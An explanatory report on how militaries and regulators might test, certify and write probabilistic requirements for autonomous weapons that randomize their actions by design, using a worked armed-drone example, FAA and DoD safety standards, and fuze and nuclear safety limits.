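# Testing and certifying autonomous systems that act at random by design

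## Deliberate randomness in military machines, and how such machines are tested

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses some of its own actions after a person has switched it on. Most such machines follow fixed rules, so they do the same thing whenever the situation is the same. An enemy who watches one for long enough can work out where it will be next, so some military machines choose partly by chance. This makes them harder to ambush, jam or shoot down, but also harder to test, since a machine that behaved well in one trial may act differently in another under exactly the same conditions.

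Such a machine follows a stochastic policy, which gives a probability for each possible action in each situation the machine can recognize. The machine picks one action at random according to those probabilities, and each pick is called a draw. The actions with a probability above zero in a situation form the support for that situation. If the situation comes up often enough, the machine will eventually take every action in the support, and it will take no others while it works as designed. A deterministic policy is the special case in which one action has probability 1 in each situation. Over a whole mission, the draws and the events around the machine together produce a behavior distribution, which is the full set of things the system may do in given conditions, with the probability of each.

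### Three sources of variation

Two flights of the same drone over the same ground differ for several reasons, only one of which is a stochastic policy. Wind, light, traffic and the enemy's behavior vary from flight to flight, so even a drone with entirely fixed rules will act differently each time.

The computer also adds variation. Different chips round numbers differently, and when several processors share a calculation, the order in which they finish can change the last digits of the result. This usually makes no difference, but when two options score almost the same, it can change which one the system chooses. This unplanned variation is incidental nondeterminism, whereas deliberate randomization comes from a random draw that designers build into the system.

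In principle, testers can separate the variation caused by the environment, deliberate randomization and incidental nondeterminism. Running the same software many times on one set of recorded sensor data removes variation from the environment. If testers also fix the seed, the starting value from which the software generates its random numbers, any remaining variation is incidental. Each source calls for different treatment. Testers sample the environment as widely as they can, and engineers try to reduce incidental nondeterminism. Deliberate randomization is a feature the customer ordered, so its absence would be a fault.

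### Why a predictable machine loses to an observer

A simple guessing game shows why a military buyer would want a machine to act at random. An uncrewed supply truck must reach an outpost each day by a north road or a south road, and an enemy team can ambush only one of them. If the truck always goes north, the team will notice after a few days of watching and then catch it every time. Alternating between the roads is no better, because the team will learn that pattern too.

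Now suppose the truck's route is drawn at random each morning, north with probability p and south with probability 1 − p. The team does best by waiting on the more likely road, where it catches the truck with probability equal to the larger of p and 1 − p. That probability is lowest when p = ½, where it is also ½. The team can't improve on this by watching for longer or by learning the value of p, because it still doesn't know that morning's draw.

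The roads are seldom equally good, though. Suppose a trip north is worth 10 units to the supply service, because the road is short, and a trip south only 6. Leaving ambushes aside, the service averages 8 units per trip if it chooses between the roads at random with equal odds, and 10 if it always goes north. It has to decide how much ordinary performance to give up for unpredictability.

### Entropy and the price of unpredictability

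In 2006 Paruchuri, Tambe and colleagues, in *Security in Multiagent Systems by Policy Randomization*, turned that decision into an optimization problem. Their main example is an uncrewed aircraft that surveys a troubled region while unknown adversaries look for gaps in its coverage. Because they assume that nobody can model the adversaries' aims or abilities, they make the aircraft as hard to predict as its mission allows, rather than calculate the best reply to a particular enemy.

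Their measure of unpredictability is entropy, which comes from information theory. For actions with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, entropy is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

With logarithms to base 2, an even choice between two roads has an entropy of 1 bit, a 90–10 choice has about 0.47 bits, and a choice whose outcome is certain has 0. Entropy is used here because it is a known lower bound on the average number of probes, or observations, that an adversary needs to identify the outcome of a draw.

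The setting is a Markov decision process, a standard model in which a machine moves between situations s, takes an action a in each, earns a reward r(s,a), and lands in the next situation j with probability p(s,a,j). Let x(s,a) be the expected number of times that the machine is in situation s and takes action a, and let αⱼ be the number of times it starts in situation j. The policy follows from these counts: the probability π(s,a) of taking action a in situation s is x(s,a) divided by the total of x over all actions in s. If a designer simply maximizes expected reward, the solution has only zeros and ones in it. An ordinary optimizer therefore produces a predictable machine, and randomness has to enter as a goal in its own right:

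maximize −(1/Σⱼ αⱼ) Σₛ Σₐ x(s,a) log π(s,a)

subject to

- Σₐ x(j,a) − Σₛ Σₐ p(s,a,j) x(s,a) = αⱼ for every situation j
- Σₛ Σₐ r(s,a) x(s,a) ≥ E_min
- x(s,a) ≥ 0 for every s and a

The optimization makes the choices as unpredictable as possible, weighting each situation by how often the machine visits it, while keeping the expected reward at or above a floor, E_min. The first constraint makes departures from each situation equal arrivals plus starts. For the supply truck, a floor of 9 units means that 10p + 6(1 − p) must be at least 9, so p must be at least ¾. The most unpredictable policy within that limit sends the truck north three days in four. Its entropy is about 0.81 bits, and the ambush team succeeds on 75% of days instead of every day.

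Paruchuri and colleagues assume a strong adversary, which can observe or estimate the machine's situation and knows its policy, whether from long observation or from espionage. Only the random draw itself has to stay hidden. The machine is generally safer against a weaker adversary.

The entropy expression is neither convex nor concave in x, so a computer is not guaranteed to solve the problem in reasonable time. The paper therefore offers two linear programs, which computers solve efficiently. Both reverse the original problem by maximizing reward subject to a minimum level of randomness. The designer supplies a highly random reference policy, usually one that gives every action the same probability, and a number β between 0 and 1. One program requires each count x(s,a) to be at least β times the count under the reference policy. The other requires each probability π(s,a) to be at least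 β times the reference probability. At β = 0, both return the predictable policy that maximizes reward. A designer with a reward target can adjust β until the program meets it.

| β | Visit floor: reward (entropy) | Probability floor: reward (entropy) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 29.14 (3.10) | 28.57 (4.24) |
| 0.4 | 26.29 (5.44) | 25.57 (6.82) |
| 0.6 | 23.43 (7.48) | 22.84 (8.69) |
| 0.8 | 20.25 (9.87) | 20.57 (9.88) |

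Paruchuri and colleagues report these results for one test problem. The entropies are well above 1 because they add up the uncertainty of successive choices along a run. At β = 0.4, the probability floor yields 0.72 units less reward than the visit floor, a loss of just under 3%, but about 25% more entropy. This is probably because a visit floor also forces the machine to keep entering situations it otherwise has no reason to enter, which restricts the solution without making its choices much harder to guess. At β = 0.8, the two floors give nearly the same results. The numbers come from a computer model and no aircraft flew, so they illustrate how reward trades off against entropy but give little indication of how much reward a real system would lose.

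Two features of the method become important once the machine carries a weapon. First, entropy is calculated without regard to what the actions are. With an even reference policy over ten actions and β = 0.4, the probability floor forces the machine to take every action at least 4% of the time, including any that a commander would never want, unless the designer has removed it from the list. Second, the reward floor applies to the average, so a policy can satisfy it while keeping a small probability of something very bad, provided the other draws make up the loss.

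### Where randomized behavior is in use

The clearest documented cases are security schedules and radios rather than weapons. From 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport used a program from Tambe's research group to randomize the times and places of vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols, which people carried out. Military radios have used deliberate randomness for decades. The US Army's SINCGARS radios change frequency about a hundred times a second in a sequence that looks random to a jammer but that friendly radios can reproduce.

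According to public descriptions, the Norwegian Naval Strike Missile makes random maneuvers in the last phase of flight to evade a ship's defenses. These descriptions include no probabilities, and "random" may mean only that the path is irregular.

There is little other public evidence of fielded weapons with a stochastic policy, partly because of official silence. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the department's review for autonomous weapons, or which would. Outsiders cannot tell from this silence whether randomized weapons are rare or secret.

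### The stages of testing

In the United States, weapons that act at random by design come under the same rules as other autonomous weapons. The central document is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which requires enough testing to give confidence that weapons "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". Adaptive adversaries are the reason for randomizing a weapon's behavior, but nobody can then anticipate any single action, only the distribution it is drawn from. The directive has no separate provision for randomized weapons.

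Developmental testing runs alongside design. Engineers and government test teams try out components, simulations and prototypes, look for faults, and compare the system with its specification while changes are still easy to make. The current guidance is the Department of Defense's advisory *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*, published in September 2025. It covers difficulties such as requirements too vague or subjective to test, and "black box" components whose performance in untested scenarios is unknown. Randomization adds another difficulty, because a team may test a scenario without encountering the random choice that causes a problem. The recommended methods include adversarial testing and runtime assurance, in which a simpler, trusted component monitors the system in operation and overrides unsafe actions.

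Test agencies independent of the developer run operational tests to find out whether the finished system works when its users operate it in realistic conditions and against a realistic enemy. For autonomous systems, the agencies follow Manual 5000.101, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024). They judge effectiveness, suitability, survivability and lethality, partly on test data they withhold from the developers. Some of the required measures suit randomized machines well because they are frequencies, such as how often the system does its task correctly and how often it performs unintended tasks.

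However, the manual does not cover reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from a reward signal. The department intends to add the field when test procedures for it mature. This is a large gap, because many reinforcement learning methods produce stochastic policies. The manual would not cover a drone that learned its random routes this way, though it would apparently cover one that got the same probabilities from a linear program. When the Department of Defense does ask testers to consider stochastic behavior, it is mainly concerned that training runs on the same data can produce different models. A stochastic policy poses a different problem for testers, because a single finished copy can act differently from one draw to the next.

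Certification is a formal finding, by an official with the power to refuse it, that a system meets stated requirements in stated conditions. Tests supply the evidence. In its directive, the Department of Defense mentions certification only in passing. It gives one under secretary oversight of standards for safety certification and tells commanders to use weapons in a manner consistent with their certification. The directive also requires a senior review, in which three top officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and three must approve it again before fielding. Among other things, they check that testing has covered possible enemy actions, to a standard in keeping with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Congress must be notified of each waiver within 30 days under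 the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

Autonomy in choosing targets triggers the senior review, whether or not the system acts at random. A missile that dodges at random on its way to a ship selected by an operator counts as semi-autonomous, so it needs the full course of testing but no senior review. The directive does not cover an unarmed surveillance drone that flies random routes, like the aircraft in the 2006 paper.

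Before a state adopts a weapon, its lawyers conduct a separate weapons review to check that its forces can use the weapon lawfully. The Department of Defense requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and a completed one before fielding. The lawyers depend on the testers because they need to know what a weapon does, and how often, before they can judge it.

### Changes ordered in 2026

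On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war (the administration's current title for the defense secretary) 90 days, until September 3, to issue an update to Directive 3000.09, with a review every year after that. In mid-August, the Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 2023 text. It is uncertain whether the update has since appeared, so anyone who relies on the 2023 wording should check that it is still in force.

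The White House also ordered standard methods for testing and evaluating AI in national security. These are due for internal review within 120 days, before any publication. They could replace parts of the 2024 manual and the 2025 guidebook, so the same check applies to both.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary that month about the risks of a rapid update, and asked what would offset them if a revision sped up fielding or shortened testing. Shorter testing would affect randomized machines more than most. A test team can learn something about a deterministic machine from one run of a scenario, but it has to run the same scenario many times with a randomized one to estimate even roughly how often each behavior occurs.

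## Certifying a distribution of behavior instead of a single behavior

A certificate for a deterministic machine can describe what the machine will do in a given situation. For a machine with a stochastic policy, the certifier has to approve a set of possible actions and the probability of each. That set may include actions that nobody has seen the machine take.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies civil aircraft in the United States, has assigned probabilities to system failures since 1982. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B* defines a failure as an occurrence after which a part no longer functions as intended. A randomized drone that takes its riskiest route is still functioning as intended, so any resulting harm comes from the approved design. Aviation's methods therefore carry over only in part.

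### A drone with three routes

An armed drone can fly to its patrol area by route A, B or C. Before each mission its software picks one at random, with probability 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C. The area is crowded with civilians on 5% of missions, and on those missions route C causes civilian harm with probability 0.01. Every other combination of route and conditions is harmless. The odds of picking each route are the same whether or not the area is crowded.

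All three routes are in the distribution's support, meaning the drone could take any of them. The average harm probability is the chance that a single use causes a defined harm, averaged over all conditions of use. A conditional harm probability is the chance of that harm given a particular situation or random draw, so one drone has many conditional harm probabilities.

| What is known | Harm probability | Calculation |
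|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the mission | 0.0001 | 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.01 |
| The area is crowded | 0.002 | 0.2 × 0.01 |
| The area is crowded and the drone has drawn C | 0.01 | given |

The highest figure is a hundred times the lowest, although all three describe the same drone. For rocket launches, the FAA's *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024) gives a formula that connects them. The expected casualties if an event happens equal the expected casualties from that event divided by its probability. For the drone, 0.0001 divided by 0.05 is 0.002, and 0.0001 divided by 0.01 (the chance of a crowded area and route C together) is 0.01. The FAA divides by the probability so that the result does not depend on how often a vehicle fails, because otherwise a disastrous failure could look acceptable just because it was rare.

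The right figure for a certificate depends on what its reader knows when making a decision. An official deciding whether to buy the drones needs the average, because multiplying it by the number of planned missions gives the expected harm. A commander who can see that the area is crowded needs 0.002, and would underestimate the risk twentyfold by relying on the average. Once the drone has drawn C, the people in the area face a risk of 0.01, which matters to anyone who can still stop the flight. A certificate should give all three figures and state when each applies. If there is room for only one, 0.002 is the best choice, since it applies when a person is about to accept the risk on behalf of people nearby.

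The average also depends on the assumption that 5% of missions are crowded. This is the least certain number in the example because nobody controls how often a war will bring the drone over a crowd, whereas designers set the 0.2 themselves. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) warn in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* that the distributions from which testers would have to sample are probably unknown for autonomous systems, even without an adversary. If 20% of missions were crowded, the average would rise to 0.0004, while the risk in a crowded area would still be 0.002.

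### Risk across a fleet

Fleet-wide risk is the chance that any copy of a system causes harm over a stated period or number of missions. If each mission has a 0.0001 chance of harming a civilian, a drone that flies 500 missions has about a 5% chance of doing so at least once. For twenty such drones, which fly 10,000 missions in total, the chance is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 63%. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) also distinguishes between a single aircraft and all aircraft of a type. It defines a "probable" failure condition as one expected at least once in the life of each airplane, and an "extremely improbable" one as not expected in the whole life of all airplanes of the type.

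A risk limit per mission does not limit fleet-wide risk unless someone also limits the number of missions. For spaceflight, the FAA has raised the idea of an annual industry-wide risk budget with SpARC450, a committee that advises it on launch and reentry rules. Some members were interested, but the committee did not agree on any approach.

Fleet-wide risk also depends on whether the drones' draws are independent, which no test of a single drone would reveal. Sparrow and colleagues point out that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same ways, possibly at the same time across a force. Randomized machines can also make the same draws without any failure, if someone loads them all with the same seed. Suppose twenty drones enter crowded areas on one day. The expected number of harmful flights is 0.04 whether or not their draws are independent. If the draws are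 independent, the chance of two or more harmful flights is about 0.07%. If all the drones make the same draw, there is a one-in-five chance that all twenty take route C, and the chance of two or more harmful flights rises to about 0.34%.

### Three shortcuts that fail

Testing a whole distribution takes a lot of work, so test teams have reason to look for a simpler method, such as testing only the most likely action. The drone's most likely action is route A, which is harmless in every condition, so the team would record zero risk no matter how many flights it made.

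Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, measured what this shortcut can miss. They used model checking, which calculates the probability of an event from a mathematical model of a machine and its surroundings. One version followed only the most likely action in each situation, while the other included every action with a probability above zero, weighted by that probability. In a game whose player climbs a wall while avoiding falling objects, the calculated chance of an eventual collision was 0 in the first version and 1 in the second. This is probably because the calculation had no time limit, so even a rare wrong move was bound to happen eventually. The two versions agreed on the other three measurements, which makes the shortcut more dangerous, because a team could get good results from it several times before it gave a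 completely wrong answer. The shortcut is also much faster. For the climbing game, it took 146 seconds, while the full check covered five times as many situations and took 1,313 seconds.

Another shortcut is to test with one fixed seed. The drone's random numbers come from a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that turns a seed into a long sequence that looks random but is always the same for that seed. Suppose a team flies a series of twenty missions, and only the seventh is over a crowded area. If the team resets the drone to the same seed before each repetition of the series, the seventh draw will be the same every time. For about 80% of seeds that draw is A or B, and the team will never see route C over a crowd, even if it repeats the series a thousand times. A fixed seed helps testers reproduce a fault they have already found, but it is a poor way to look for new ones, and a worse one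 if the manufacturer picks the seed.

The team could also switch off the randomness and tell the drone which route to fly. This is the best of the shortcuts, because testing every route in every condition can reveal that C is harmful in crowded areas. However, these tests don't measure how often the drone would choose C on its own, so they would not detect a software fault that raised the probability of C from 0.2 to 0.6. Such a fault would triple the risk, to 0.0003 on average and 0.006 in crowded areas.

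The software that makes the random draw is part of the machine, so testers have to test it too. Gambling regulators already take this view. The August 2026 text of the Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 14*, for example, defines a gambling machine's "control program" to include the software that generates its random numbers.

### New probabilities make a new system

Designers can store the route probabilities in a data file, separate from the program that reads it. An update can then change the drone's behavior without changing any code. Suppose commanders want a less predictable drone, so the designers give every route a probability of at least 0.3. Raising β in the linear programs of Paruchuri and colleagues would have this effect. The probability of route C rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the average risk from 0.0001 to 0.00015, and the risk in crowded areas from 0.002 to 0.003. The support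 and the risk once the drone has drawn C stay the same, but two of the three figures in the old certificate are now a third too low.

Nevada treats a change in a gambling machine's odds as a change to the machine. The Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 14* (2022) defines a "modification" of an approved gambling device to include changes to its control program and, with some exceptions, to its theoretical hold percentage, the share of bets that the machine should keep in the long run. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Regulation 14* (2025), a draft from December, also counts a new hold percentage as a variation of the game.

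A hold percentage is only an average, though, and a weapon certificate would have to specify more. If the drone drew C twice as often but flew over crowds half as often, its average risk would still be 0.0001, but the risk in each crowded area would double to 0.004. The certificate should therefore record the probability of each action and the conditions in which that probability applies.

An enemy adapts within days, faster than a certification office can respond. If every adjustment needed a new certificate, commanders would either keep a policy that the enemy had learned or ignore the rule. Certifiers could avoid this by approving a range of mixtures in advance. Both the average risk and the risk in crowded areas rise in proportion to the probability of C. A certificate that allows any mixture with C at or below 0.2 would therefore keep the average risk at or below 0.0001 and the risk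 in crowded areas at or below 0.002, as long as no more than 5% of missions are in crowded areas. Commanders could then change the mixture every day within that range without a new certificate. Such a range would be much harder to calculate for a policy with thousands of situations.

### Judging the average, the worst action or the tail

The reason to judge a weapon by its average is that the average includes everyone who gets hurt. If two weapons do the same job over the same missions, the one with the lower average harms fewer people, but a certifier who looked only at worst cases might choose the other. However, safe missions dilute the average. If the drone flew many more missions over empty desert, until only 1% of its missions were over crowded places, its average would fall to 0.00002, but the risk to people in a crowd would stay the same.

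Aviation certifiers restrict what an applicant may average. The FAA defines average probability as the number of failures predicted over the operating life of all airplanes of a type, divided by their total flight hours. For a catastrophic failure condition, the limit is about one in a billion per flight hour. But when a failure occurs only in certain operations or phases of flight, the risk has to meet the limit under those conditions. Applicants should also usually assume a probability of 1 for conditions the airplane is designed to meet, such as landing in very poor visibility. By that reasoning, a drone designed to fly over crowds would have to meet its limit at 0.002.

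It is less clear how a certifier should treat the draw itself. One could argue that the drone is also designed to fly route C, assign that route a probability of 1, and arrive at 0.01. But the 0.2 probability of drawing route C is the number known most reliably in the calculation, and ignoring it would make the safety case less accurate. Using it seems reasonable when a commander is deciding whether to launch, provided that testers have confirmed it.

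The worst action in the support deserves a separate check, because the drone will eventually take it. The FAA applies similar logic to single failures. Designers must assume that any one part will fail, whatever the odds, and show that the failure would not be catastrophic. They may leave out a failure if any experienced person would agree that it simply would not happen, but they may not use a probability calculation to justify leaving it out. A separate check of the worst action works even if the certifier has the wrong probabilities or somebody changes them later.

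But a limit on the worst action cannot replace a limit on the average. If a second drone had a harm probability of 0.01 on every route and every mission, its worst action would be as dangerous as the first drone's, but it would cause a hundred times as much harm on average. With only a limit on the worst action, the certifier would also reach the same verdict on route C whether the drone took it on one flight in five or one in a million.

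The tail is a compromise between the two. It consists of the riskiest missions, up to a chosen share of the total, and the certifier averages the risk over those missions alone. For the drone, the average is 0.01 over the worst 1% of missions, 0.002 over the worst 5%, and 0.0001 over all missions. These are the three figures from the table, all given by one measure with different cutoffs. However, somebody has to choose the cutoff, and a situation much rarer than the cutoff can still barely change the average. One that arose once in a million missions and always caused harm would add only 0.0001 to the risk of the worst 1%. The tail also depends on the rarest events, which test flights are least likely to produce.

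Regulators of airplanes and rockets combine limits on risk. In 2024 the FAA added a limit for catastrophes caused by two failures, when either failure could stay hidden for more than one flight. Once one hidden failure has happened, the remaining risk of catastrophe must be no more than about one in 100,000 per flight hour. Without this limit, an airplane could have a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe per hour after a hidden failure and still meet the average limit of one in a billion per hour, as long as the hidden failure was rare enough.

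For launches, the eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* limits expected casualties among the general public to 0.0001 per launch and the risk to any one person to one in a million. Operators must also guard against rare disasters, for example by showing that no foreseeable type of failure would cause more than 0.001 expected casualties if it happened. The FAA tells operators to calculate this figure for intervals of one second or less, unless they can show that longer ones are adequate, so that short periods of high risk aren't averaged out over a long flight.

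If each harmful flight caused one casualty, the drone would only just meet the first limit. Whether it met the conditional limit would depend on what the certifier assumed. If the certifier assumes only that the drone has drawn route C, the risk is 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.0005, which passes. If the certifier also assumes that there is a crowd below, the risk is 0.01, ten times the limit. Certifiers therefore have to fix the conditions before they set the limit, or an applicant will choose conditions under which the drone passes.

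SpARC450 recommends that the FAA remove the conditional limit from the launch rules. It accepts that the current options can work well for vertical launches, but reports that the calculation has proved virtually impossible for vehicles returning from orbit, because debris could fall on so much land. It also objects that the figure ignores reliability, so even a very dependable vehicle can fail to meet the limit. This objection is fair for rockets, because their builders work for years to make failures rarer but can never rule them out. It has less force against a limit on random draws, because the drone's designers chose the 0.2 and could have chosen zero.

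## Writing performance requirements as probabilities

A certifier needs a limit to check a drone's risk against, and the buyer has to set that limit before designers start work. Buyers set limits in requirements, which state what a system must or must not do for the buyer to accept it. For a machine that acts at random, many requirements have to be stated as probabilities, because taking route C may be tolerable on one mission in a hundred but not on one in two.

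### Why requirements for autonomous systems go wrong

Performance requirements for autonomous systems are often poor even when the system does nothing at random. The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook gives the example of a robot arm that should avoid objects while it picks up a tool. Some engineers write requirements so detailed that they contradict each other, since the arm must not touch objects but must grasp the tool. They may also list the objects to avoid, which leaves the arm free to hit anything else. Other engineers leave the behavior out because they consider it untestable, so the designer has to guess what the buyer wants.

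Planners leave many assumptions unstated because they can rely on people to infer them. This is part of what makes requirements for autonomous systems hard to write. An action that is right in one situation may be wrong in another, so the Department of Defense wants requirements to cover which actions are available and when each is correct. For a randomized machine, requirements also have to cover how often it may take each action. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) adds that a requirement should be testable in practice as well as in principle. Testers could in principle check a limit of one harmful mission in a billion, but they would have to fly billions of missions.

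Suppose the buyer of the armed drone writes that it "shall behave unpredictably while minimizing civilian harm". No tester could check this. The buyer doesn't say who should find the drone unpredictable, or what that observer already knows. Taken literally, minimizing harm means never taking off, or at least never flying route C, even though using C makes the drone harder to predict. The buyer also doesn't say how much of one goal to give up for the other. Paruchuri and colleagues resolved a similar conflict by maximizing one goal and requiring a minimum level of the other.

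### The parts of a testable requirement

A better version of the second half would read, "On missions over crowded areas, the probability that the drone causes civilian harm shall be at most 0.002 per mission, shown with 95% confidence." It specifies an event, a condition, a unit of exposure, a maximum probability and a confidence level.

The event has to be something that two observers would count the same way. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, reports the definition of civilian harm that the department added to its hazard standard in September 2023. The definition covers civilian deaths and injuries, and damage to civilian objects, that result from military operations during hostilities. It also includes other adverse effects on the civilian population, to be considered as far as practicable, but these are too open-ended for a test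 team to count. A requirement for the drone could cover only deaths, injuries and damage, and leave the other effects to planners. It might also set a separate, lower limit on the probability of events that harm many people, because otherwise a mission that injures one person counts the same as one that kills forty.

The condition also needs a measurable definition. "Crowded" could mean that a named data source recorded more than a set number of people per square kilometer an hour before takeoff. Without such a definition, a contractor could classify a busy market as uncrowded and test the drone against the wrong limit.

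The confidence level sets how strong the evidence must be. At 95%, testers must use a test that a drone over the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. The number of flights needed grows quickly as the limit gets smaller.

The buyer also has to describe the enemy, since the enemy affects both harm and unpredictability. For example, an enemy might draw civilians toward the drone's routes, which would put more than 5% of missions over crowds. The description should cover what the enemy knows, what it can do to the drone, and how many routes it can ambush at once.

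Some actions must have a probability of exactly zero. These belong on a separate list, because a limit on average harm can't rule out a rare action.

### Choosing the unit

The drone's average harm probability is 0.0001 per mission. If missions are independent, the chance of at least one harmful mission in a campaign of 5,000 is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^5,000, or 39%. The chance of two or more is about 9%. An official who wanted at most a 5% chance of any harm during the campaign would have to set the limit at roughly 0.00001 per mission.

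If the limit is per flight hour, a contractor can improve the result by making flights longer. Spending four hours on each mission instead of two halves the drone's harm per hour, even though every mission is as dangerous as before. A limit per engagement (an attack on a target) excludes harm on missions when the drone never fires. The mission is the best unit here because the drone draws one route per mission, but the buyer should also state how many missions the approval covers.

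### Requirements on the randomness itself

A drone could meet every limit on harm by always flying route A, so the buyer also needs requirements on the randomness. Entropy is an obvious candidate. If the drone chooses among three routes with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, its choice has an entropy of 1.49 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58.

Entropy alone can mislead, though. A drone with six routes might fly one of them 70% of the time and each of the others 6% of the time. Its entropy is also about 1.58 bits, higher than that of the drone with three routes, but an enemy with a single ambush team would guess its route correctly 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the other drone. Capping the probability of any one route limits how often a single guess can succeed. But a drone could meet a cap of 0.5 by splitting its missions evenly between two routes and never using the third, so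 the buyer needs both a cap and a minimum entropy.

Both have to apply to the next draw, given everything the enemy has already seen. Otherwise, a tester who only counted how often the drone took each route would credit a drone that alternates between routes A and B with 1 bit of entropy, even though it is as predictable as the alternating supply truck.

### The drone's requirements, rewritten

With these parts, the buyer can replace the vague sentence with a set of requirements that testers can check. The numbers are illustrative.

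| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Average harm | With at most 5% of missions over crowded areas, the probability of civilian harm is at most 0.0001 per mission. |
| Harm over crowds | On missions over crowded areas, the probability is at most 0.002 per mission. |
| Harm after the draw | On those missions, once the drone has drawn a route, the probability is at most 0.01, whichever route it is. |
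| Confidence | Tests and analysis support all three harm limits with 95% confidence. |
| Total exposure | The fleet flies at most 5,000 missions before officials review the risk again. |
| Zero list | The drone never releases a weapon before it reaches the patrol area, leaves its assigned airspace, or flies a route other than A, B or C. |
| Cap | No route has a probability above 0.5. |
| Minimum entropy | Each choice of route has an entropy of at least 1.4 bits. |
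| Adversary | The cap and the minimum entropy hold against an enemy that knows the route probabilities and all past routes, but not the seed, and can ambush one route at a time. |

As designed, the drone meets all of these requirements, but its harm probabilities are exactly at the limits. That is too close, because such a drone would pass a 95% confidence test no more than 5% of the time. Designers could create a margin by changing the route probabilities to 0.45 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.15 for C. Average harm would fall to 0.000075 and harm over crowds to 0.0015, while the entropy would be 1.46 bits, still above the minimum. The risk after drawing C would stay at 0.01, so only making route C safer could create a margin there.

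Requirements on randomness can also conflict with requirements on harm, much like the robot arm's requirements. Suppose the buyer adds route C over crowds to the zero list. Over crowds, the drone can then fly only A or B, and a choice between two routes has an entropy of at most 1 bit. To reach 1.4 bits, the drone has to fly C on at least 11.5% of missions, however dangerous C is. To ban C over crowds, the buyer would have to lower the minimum there to 1 bit.

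Whether this would make the drone easier to ambush depends on how many ambush teams the enemy has. One team guesses the route correctly half the time, whether the drone uses all three routes with the original probabilities or splits its flights evenly between A and B. Two teams would catch the drone 80% of the time in the first case and every time in the second. If the enemy has only one team, using route C gains nothing by this measure, and there is little reason to expose a crowd to the drone.

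### Numerical limits already in use for weapons

Weapons buyers have set safety limits as probabilities for decades. One example is the US standard for fuzes, the devices that set off a munition's explosive. A fuze first arms, which removes the safeguards, and then functions, or fires. *MIL-STD-1316E*, the 1998 revision, limits how often the safety system may fail to prevent each step. Revision F has since replaced it, and *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F Notice 1* (2023) confirmed that F was still current, so a contract writer should take the figures from F.

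The best-known limits are for nuclear weapons. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) traces them to two accidents involving B-52 bombers, each carrying four nuclear weapons. One collided with a refueling aircraft over Palomares, Spain, in January 1966, and the other crashed near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968. Neither accident caused a nuclear explosion, but both spread radioactive material. In March 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon's Military Liaison Committee, sent numerical limits to the Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for weapon design. The same limits appear in the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014), last amended in 2021.

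| Event | Condition | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fuze arms or functions | Before anyone deliberately starts the arming sequence | 1 in 1,000,000 fuzes |
| Fuze arms | Arming has started, munition still in the launch tube | 1 in 10,000 fuzes |
| Fuze functions | Arming has started, munition still in the launch tube | 1 in 1,000,000 fuzes |
| Fuze arms | After arming starts or the munition leaves the tube, before it is a safe distance away | 1 in 1,000 fuzes |
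| Nuclear warhead detonates | Normal storage and operation, before launch | 1 in 1,000,000,000 per warhead lifetime |
| Nuclear warhead detonates | Abnormal conditions, before launch | 1 in 1,000,000 per exposure or accident |
| Nuclear warhead detonates | After launch, before the final arming signal | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear yield above 4 pounds of TNT | The warhead's explosive goes off at any one point | 1 in 1,000,000 |

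Each limit has an event and a condition, and most also have an explicit unit. The nuclear limits separate normal from abnormal conditions. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* describes abnormal conditions as those that nobody expects in ordinary operations but that could credibly occur, such as a fire, a lightning strike or an aircraft crash. The limit for abnormal conditions is therefore a conditional harm probability, like the drone's 0.002 over crowds. The department also sets separate requirements for safety and reliability. The drone's buyer should do the same, because a drone that never found a target could still meet every requirement in the rewritten set.

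These limits are a better model for the form of a requirement than for its numbers. Like the FAA's limits on failures, they cover only malfunctions. The fuze limits also apply only until the munition is a safe distance away, or until friendly forces and equipment no longer need protection, so they don't cover civilians near the target.

### Hazard levels in MIL-STD-882E

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E, applies to military systems in general. Engineers give each hazard a severity and a probability level, and a table combines the two into a risk level. Any hazard that could cause a death is in the highest severity category, "catastrophic". For such hazards, the standard's example probabilities lead to these risk levels:

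| Probability level | Probability | Risk level |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 0.1 or more | High |
| Probable | 0.01 to 0.1 | High |
| Occasional | 0.001 to 0.01 | High |
| Remote | 0.000001 to 0.001 | Serious |
| Improbable | Below 0.000001 | Medium |
| Eliminated | Cannot occur | Eliminated |

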